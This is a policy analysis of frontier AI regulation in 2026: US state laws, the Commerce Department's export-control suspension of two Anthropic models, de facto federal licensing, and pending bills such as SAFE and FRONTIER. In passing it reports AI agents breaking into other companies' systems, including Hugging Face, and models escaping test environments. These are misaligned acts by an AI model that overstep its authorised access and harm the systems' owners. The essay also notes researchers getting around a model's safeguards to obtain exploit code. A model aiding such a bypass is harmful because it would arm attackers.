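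Law firms give different starting dates for Illinois's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the safety framework and audit requirements start in 2028, and that disclosures to the state and whistleblower duties start in 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, also put the transparency reports in 2028. Large developers will have to publish frameworks for California and New York by January 2027 anyway, so the difference mainly affects when Illinois can punish them.

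### The laws side by side

Fines under the American laws are small for the companies covered. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue, while EU fines can reach 3%. A bad report may cost such a company more through lost customers or lawsuits than through the fine.

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Timing | Power to block a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
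| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or Commission designation | Notify, assess and reduce risks, report incidents; model report under the code | In force; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | No approval step; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI measures | Public service able to shape opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch | Yes, before launch | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of service |
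| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors who seek designation or registration | Standards for AI auditors | SB 813 criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None | SB 813: an auditor can lose its designation |
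| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, registration, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | None on safety grounds; large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue template | Framework, transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, annual audit | From January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

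## How voluntary US review came to work like a license in 2026

Congress has not passed a federal counterpart to these state laws, but in 2026 the Trump administration gained a large say over when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their best models to the public. It relied on testing agreements, an executive order that disclaims licensing, and an export-control letter that gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

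### Testing by agreement

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Each company would give NIST access to its major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements didn't cover all frontier developers or provide for public reporting on the tests.

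The agreements left release decisions to the companies, and Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer says only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and major technology companies, along with the US government, could test it, under a program called Project Glasswing.

On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. The White House was preparing an executive order that month, but Trump postponed it. On June 2 he signed a lighter version that cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

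### What Executive Order 14409 promised

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. A model would count as a "covered frontier model" if the NSA's director judged that it had passed the classified cyber benchmark. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government the 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model first.

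The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. If the developer of the flaw-finding model planned to give it to partners on October 1, officials could examine it from September 1. The order doesn't specify how long partners would have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

Government access would be subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the content of those rules to the later framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that participating companies may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, and that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

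The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies only to the section that sets up the review. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a license under export law, and it did so ten days later.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards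 before the launch. So Anthropic had already given officials the kind of early look that the executive order requested.

Amazon researchers then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After officials learned of the researchers' report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

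Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says he threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

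This was formally a license requirement for foreign access, but it shut the models down for everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that export controls usually depend on physical goods, which inspectors can trace by serial number or check in storage. A cloud model has no inventory to inspect, and its users register with little more than an email address.

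Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Commerce normally proposes a rule and invites public comment before imposing a new requirement. This kind of letter lets the department tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately, as Lawfare explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

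Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed, partly because customers who prompt a model never receive the model itself.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

Anthropic had no chance to respond before the order took effect. The letter explained how to apply for a license and said the requirement would last "until further notice". The models would have stayed off-limits to foreign nationals while an application was pending, so any delay by Commerce would have had the same effect as a refusal. Anthropic could also have gone to court, but it chose to negotiate.

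One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A company that depends on a model can lose access overnight and have no part in the talks to restore it.

Early accounts of the government's reasons seem to conflict. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald). Both accounts can be true if the letter named a type of risk but gave no evidence for it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government kept the letter secret, and the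 public could read it only because Bloomberg published a copy on June 16.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many of the older and weaker models it tested, some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstrated exploit. If that's right, the Amazon report revealed a gap in the safeguards but not a new danger. However, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government hasn't published an assessment to compare it with.

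### How Anthropic got its models back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained restricted. For those few days, officials approved individual users of a commercial product, much as a licensing authority might approve a narrow release.

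Lutnick removed the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days. According to DW, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

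The same day, Anthropic also committed to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. It would tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and show them its reports on misuse before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, so it's hard to tell what Commerce had demanded and what Anthropic would have done anyway.

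HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. Lifting the restriction doesn't by itself delete any data the company has already collected. Immigration officers could be interested in that data, even though Commerce imposed the rule to keep a model away from foreign spies.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

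OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Instead it released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release after it showed them its plans and the model's capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told customers that this was "bad news" and that the company was working with officials to make the model widely available quickly.

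On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The sequence looks like a licensing process. OpenAI submitted its plans, officials asked for a narrower release, and the wider release waited until they were satisfied. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the Axios report as the point at which government approval of public releases became formal. That's too strong, because Axios chose the phrase and OpenAI had described a request, not an order.

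OpenAI publicly cited no law that required it to wait. It had less protection than a company that receives a formal refusal, because it had no written decision to challenge in court. It could have ignored the request, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models in a single evening.

OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The framework due in August was supposed to provide such a process.

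### A framework that few people have read

Administration officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. The companies accepted it, but the administration said it would not publish the framework. Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan drew on people familiar with the process and other news reports for her account, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). She reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. One of her sources said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

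Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release. They should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will receive but leaves earlier internal use unreviewed. Officials from several agencies would review the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who accessed it.

The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan thinks this could apply to the developer's own staff. If so, it would restrict internal use more than any US law in force does, though only during the review and only for companies that volunteer.

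Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That could help American companies that publish their weights by sparing them the review, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that the government has examined. Chinese open-weight models, which worry officials in Washington, would also avoid review.

Keeping the rules private makes it harder for companies to volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the briefing wouldn't take part because they knew too little about the process. The benchmark has to stay secret to remain useful, but that reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, any appeal process or the criteria for choosing partners.

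In October the Federation of American Scientists noted that NIST still had no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It suggested that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that a rural hospital or a small software company could see whether it might qualify. Early access helps defenders fix their software, but it also gives a business a head start over its competitors.

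The secrecy also matters for compliance records. The executive order called for rules on use and nondisclosure, but a developer's employees and customers can't read them, so they can't tell whether another agency may see the test results or whether an investigator may use them as a lead.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) made another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check that their systems behave as intended, and to try to prevent AI tools from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways. The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic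 had broken into other companies' systems.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups, infrastructure operators and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to RTTNews' *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026).

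Its membership brings intelligence, consumer protection and military research into one body. That could prevent agencies from making conflicting demands on a developer. It could also make it easier for one agency to pass records from a voluntary review to another with very different powers, unless binding rules prevent this.

The Force met the six companies on December 3 and set the accord's first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the White House's account of those deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee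 meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which remains nonbinding. The deadlines will show whether the companies have done what they promised, but none requires a company to wait for an auditor's report before releasing a model. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, also doesn't specify a consequence for missing a deadline. The accord may produce many new records about model safety without giving the government a way to refuse permission for a release.

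### Could a developer say no?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes technology regulation, also called the August arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The charge is harder to dismiss as partisan because critics with such different politics agree on it.

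The administration's first argument is the text of its own order, which makes the review voluntary and rules out reading it as a license requirement. It can also point out that the letter to Anthropic was sent under a separate law, after a report about a specific product already on sale, and that Commerce withdrew the requirement within three weeks. In July, the Congressional Research Service still described the review as voluntary and warned that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

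The Center for American Progress says the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before the June letter. The June order is therefore weak evidence that Commerce punishes developers for refusing a review. It more strongly suggests that a review gives developers little security, since officials can examine a model before launch and still force it offline three days later.

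For closed models with strong hacking abilities, the review probably did work as de facto licensing in June and July. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for officials before expanding it, and refusing could have put its whole product at risk. The claim is weaker for open-weight models, which the framework reportedly doesn't cover, and for the September accord, which has no approval step. It's uncertain how much pressure developers have felt since August. The best test would be a company that declined a review, released its model and faced no retaliation, but outsiders might not hear about it because the government hasn't said which models it reviews.

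The arrangement also lacks most of the protections that normally come with a license, such as public criteria, written reasons and a deadline for the decision. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use this freedom to give a political ally early access or hold back a competitor of a company the president has invested in. It presents these abuses as hypothetical and acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

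Several critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. Anthropic said so on the night of the order, but objected that the process wasn't transparent, fair or based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish an export control with technical thresholds, so all developers would know which abilities concern the department. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

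## Bills that would require approval before release

The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to put into law the power to restrict dangerous models. By early December 2026, several members had drafted bills to do this, but none had passed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER as the three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who can stop a model, when and on what finding they can do so, and who can overrule the decision.

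### Approval for each model

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private evaluators called independent verification organizations would test the model, and the developer would have to wait for approval even if nobody had found a problem.

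Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This is consistent with the release of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI waited for officials before widening access. But a developer refused approval under a statute would normally have a formal decision to challenge in court, and OpenAI had no such decision.

Schiff bases his case for federal oversight on competition. At a technology summit in October, he said companies face too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slows down for safety may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a good reason to bind every developer to the same rule, but it supports a mandatory test or an emergency power about as well as it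 supports a license.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues more directly for a process for deciding whether a model is safe to release. He compares it to the checks that other products with broad effects on health and safety already go through. He concedes that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical in August, but says the capabilities that could cause it, especially in cyberattacks, were already real.

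Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would get charters from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after 10 years. High-risk systems would also have to be tested in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release.

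The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter. Letting Congress decide would also increase the danger of favoritism that Castro described, because a company's existence could depend on how its executives get along with the majority party.

### Mandatory tests, with and without a veto

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 outline called for licenses, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has the staff with security clearances and the classified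 computers that Khan found lacking elsewhere.

The bill bans deploying a model without complying with the program, which clearly stops a developer that skips the test. But a developer that took the test and did badly would seem to have complied, so the bill is closer to a mandatory evaluation than to a license. Kwon and Casper pointed out that it also leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

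The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. In September Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would test the model and recommend fixes, but the developer would make the final decision.

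OpenAI's plan would make developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan notes that this would attach consequences to the plan's other duties. But OpenAI states liability as a single principle, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

The SAFE AI Act would combine mandatory tests with a veto over release. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy says developers should show that they have prepared carefully before their models are widely used.

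Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. They say it would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. A model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

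SAFE would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how many resources go into building them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A test at release can't prevent such research, because by then the research has already produced the model.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. With a new frontier model every six months, three generations would come out before then. A much shorter delay could produce weak tests, though, because a regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards.

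### Emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under their bill, the government would license examiners, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), rather than the models themselves. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months.

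The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the IVO assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose in one respect, since a model with very large medical benefits could pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The IVO would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This exception gives the IVO a reason to report problems in writing, even though the developer is its customer.

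A bad assessment would not by itself stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined in the bill as one that is present or impending. The bill's definition of catastrophe resembles New York's and excludes information publicly available in similar form.

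The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the restriction again.

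Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

Anthropic would have had more protection under these rules than it had in June. Lutnick's requirement lasted "until further notice", while a FRONTIER order has an end date and a hearing. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, because he cited a different danger, the use of the models by foreign military intelligence.

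The emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, which would help them exempt harmless models as training runs grow, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. The emergency power would therefore not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it turned out to give serious help with a weapon.

Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision by December 4.

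The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep a working way to shut down their systems. After hearing from the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow its system down or switch it off. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

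Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to others, and the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials counted each new model as a separate system, no model would meet that condition on the day of its release.

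### A judge, a waiting period or a ban

Anthropic's October draft legislation would require the government to get a court order before it could stop a model. It uses the familiar thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and bars any other agency from suspending a model. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, an order takes effect first and the developer then has to challenge it. A slow court would therefore hurt the developer under FRONTIER and the public under Anthropic's draft, unless officials could get a temporary order while the judge considered the case.

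Under Amodei's outline of November 30, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The wait would give evaluators time to study a model before its successor depended on it, and would also apply to models that never reach customers. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which suggests that at least one company can manage a delay of that length.

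Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI instead of requiring approval for it, and Casar says that slowing its development is not enough. The banned systems would include those that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These systems could not be approved whatever their test results, but officials would still need a test to decide which systems the ban covers. Current models already exceed most people at some mental tasks and fail at others.

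| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When | On what ground | Check on that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Before release | The model lacks approval | Independent organizations do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Before release, or in an emergency | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; for an emergency order, serious and immediate danger | Sponsors promise due process |
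| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department program | Before release | The developer has not complied with the testing program | The developer can remove the bar by complying |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | During development, internal use or deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders expire; hearing and court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After a covered incident | An incident outside structured testing | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
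| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | After officials persuade a judge | Risk of $1 billion in damage, or 50 deaths or serious injuries | The judge decides first |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Nobody | CAISI tests before release | None; CAISI can only recommend fixes | The developer publishes the findings and its response |

### A bioweapon finding ten days before launch

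Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives novices serious help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer is one of the largest, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and plans to launch it ten days after the finding.

Under MONITOR, the developer may not release the model on day 1 unless it already has approval. On day 10, it has to cancel the launch if the regulator is still undecided. On day 40, it is either still waiting or has improved its safeguards and persuaded the regulator to approve the model. If the regulator had approved the model before the tester's discovery, it would need the power to withdraw that approval.

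Under SAFE, the tester could be a government evaluator working in the developer's offices, so officials might know about the problem on day 1. By day 10 the Commerce Secretary could have blocked the release. The model would still be off the market on day 40 unless the Secretary had lifted the block. But if this happened within 18 months of the bill's passage, the Secretary would probably have only the emergency power. The developer could then argue that a model it had not yet released posed no immediate danger.

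The result under the July version of FRONTIER depends on who employs the tester. If the tester works for the developer's IVO, and the IVO decides that the risk is imminent, the IVO must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If it does so on day 3 and the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 4, the developer cannot launch on day 10, and the order can also stop its staff from using the model. On day 40 the order has nine days left. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order on day 49, the restriction could last until day 139.

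The developer could win at a hearing before then, for example by showing that the model's instructions were already available in any good library. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof and might have to reveal classified information about weapons to meet it.

The 72-hour rule doesn't apply if the tester is an employee of the developer. A worrying test result is also not a "critical safety incident" under the bill, which reserves that term for events such as stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and deception by the model. A large developer must report catastrophic risks from its models, but officials could still learn late about the risk this test found. If the Secretary has not acted by day 10, the developer can launch the model as long as its own safety framework allows it. If the developer also publishes the weights that day, an order on day 12 would come too late to recover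 the copies.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend a fix before release. Once its testing time ran out, however, the developer could publish the finding with a response, release the model, and keep selling it. Few companies would want to release a model alongside an official report that it helps people make pathogens. But a developer that disagrees with the finding is more likely to go ahead, so a veto matters most in those cases.

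If the government takes no action for 40 days, MONITOR keeps a model off the market, while FRONTIER and OpenAI's proposal let the developer sell it. MONITOR would also hold back harmless models in this way, and these would probably be much more common than dangerous ones.

### Preemption and the new Congress

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats can bring bills to the floor from January, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reported, could also veto a bill that passed. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, including about 31 Republicans in the House and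 11 in the Senate. If a bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats have not settled on one plan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The principles are a guide for drafting, so they don't by themselves give anyone the power to block a model. AP reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill or on whether federal rules should preempt (override) state ones.

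The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters wanted uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen many state laws on AI development for three years.

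Opponents feared that companies would use such a clause to attack state laws more widely. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft, expecting the industry to "weaponize" it in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, also objected to the draft, arguing that its audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk.

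Trahan's revision would preempt only weaker state laws. SAFE would also let states go further than the federal minimum, and Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR doesn't preempt stronger state laws either. This removes the objection of many state lawmakers, but also much of what attracted supporters who wanted one national standard. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak while California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same template. It would become much stronger if one of them added its own power to block releases, because a developer might then have to satisfy two authorities before releasing the same model.

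## Constitutional and statutory limits on requiring a license

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer whose launch it delayed would probably sue. The developer could argue that the license restricts speech, that Congress never gave the agency the power it used, or that the agency acted without fair procedures. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech, so the outcome of such a case is uncertain. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who both come from AI safety organizations, expect courts to uphold a carefully written license, but they also set out the arguments that could defeat one.

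### Code, weights and outputs

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government classified encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed an export license to publish his program, Snuffle, online. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It also objected that the licensing process set no time limit for applications referred to the President and gave rejected applicants no meaningful access to a court.

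No court has to follow *Bernstein* today, though lawyers can still borrow the panel's reasoning. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could. The panel had also said that its ruling did not cover all software, and it had left open the status of object code, the version a machine runs.

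Mark and Scher think this reasoning would protect a frontier model's training code but not its weights. Engineers write training code in a readable language, discuss it and teach it, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of weights, which only control what a machine does. A developer that publishes its weights could reply that researchers study them too, and that the machine produces language.

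Courts are unlikely to give a model its own rights, but the people who write with one have rights, and so do their readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, regardless of its authors' rights. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model.

The strength of a speech claim would also depend on which activity needs a license. The claim would be weakest against a license to train a model, because that mostly governs the use of chips, and stronger against a license to publish weights or offer a chatbot to the public.

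### Whether a safety license is neutral

The government's best answer is that it is regulating what a model does, not the views in its output. Courts have accepted similar arguments about other software. In 2000 a federal appeals court let regulators require registration from the sellers of a program that told customers when to buy and sell futures. Customers followed the program's signals mechanically, so the court treated it more like a machine than like advice. A year later the same court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the code was partly speech but found that the law targeted what the program did.

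If a court agreed that an AI license was content-neutral, the government would have to show only that the license was substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids should qualify too.

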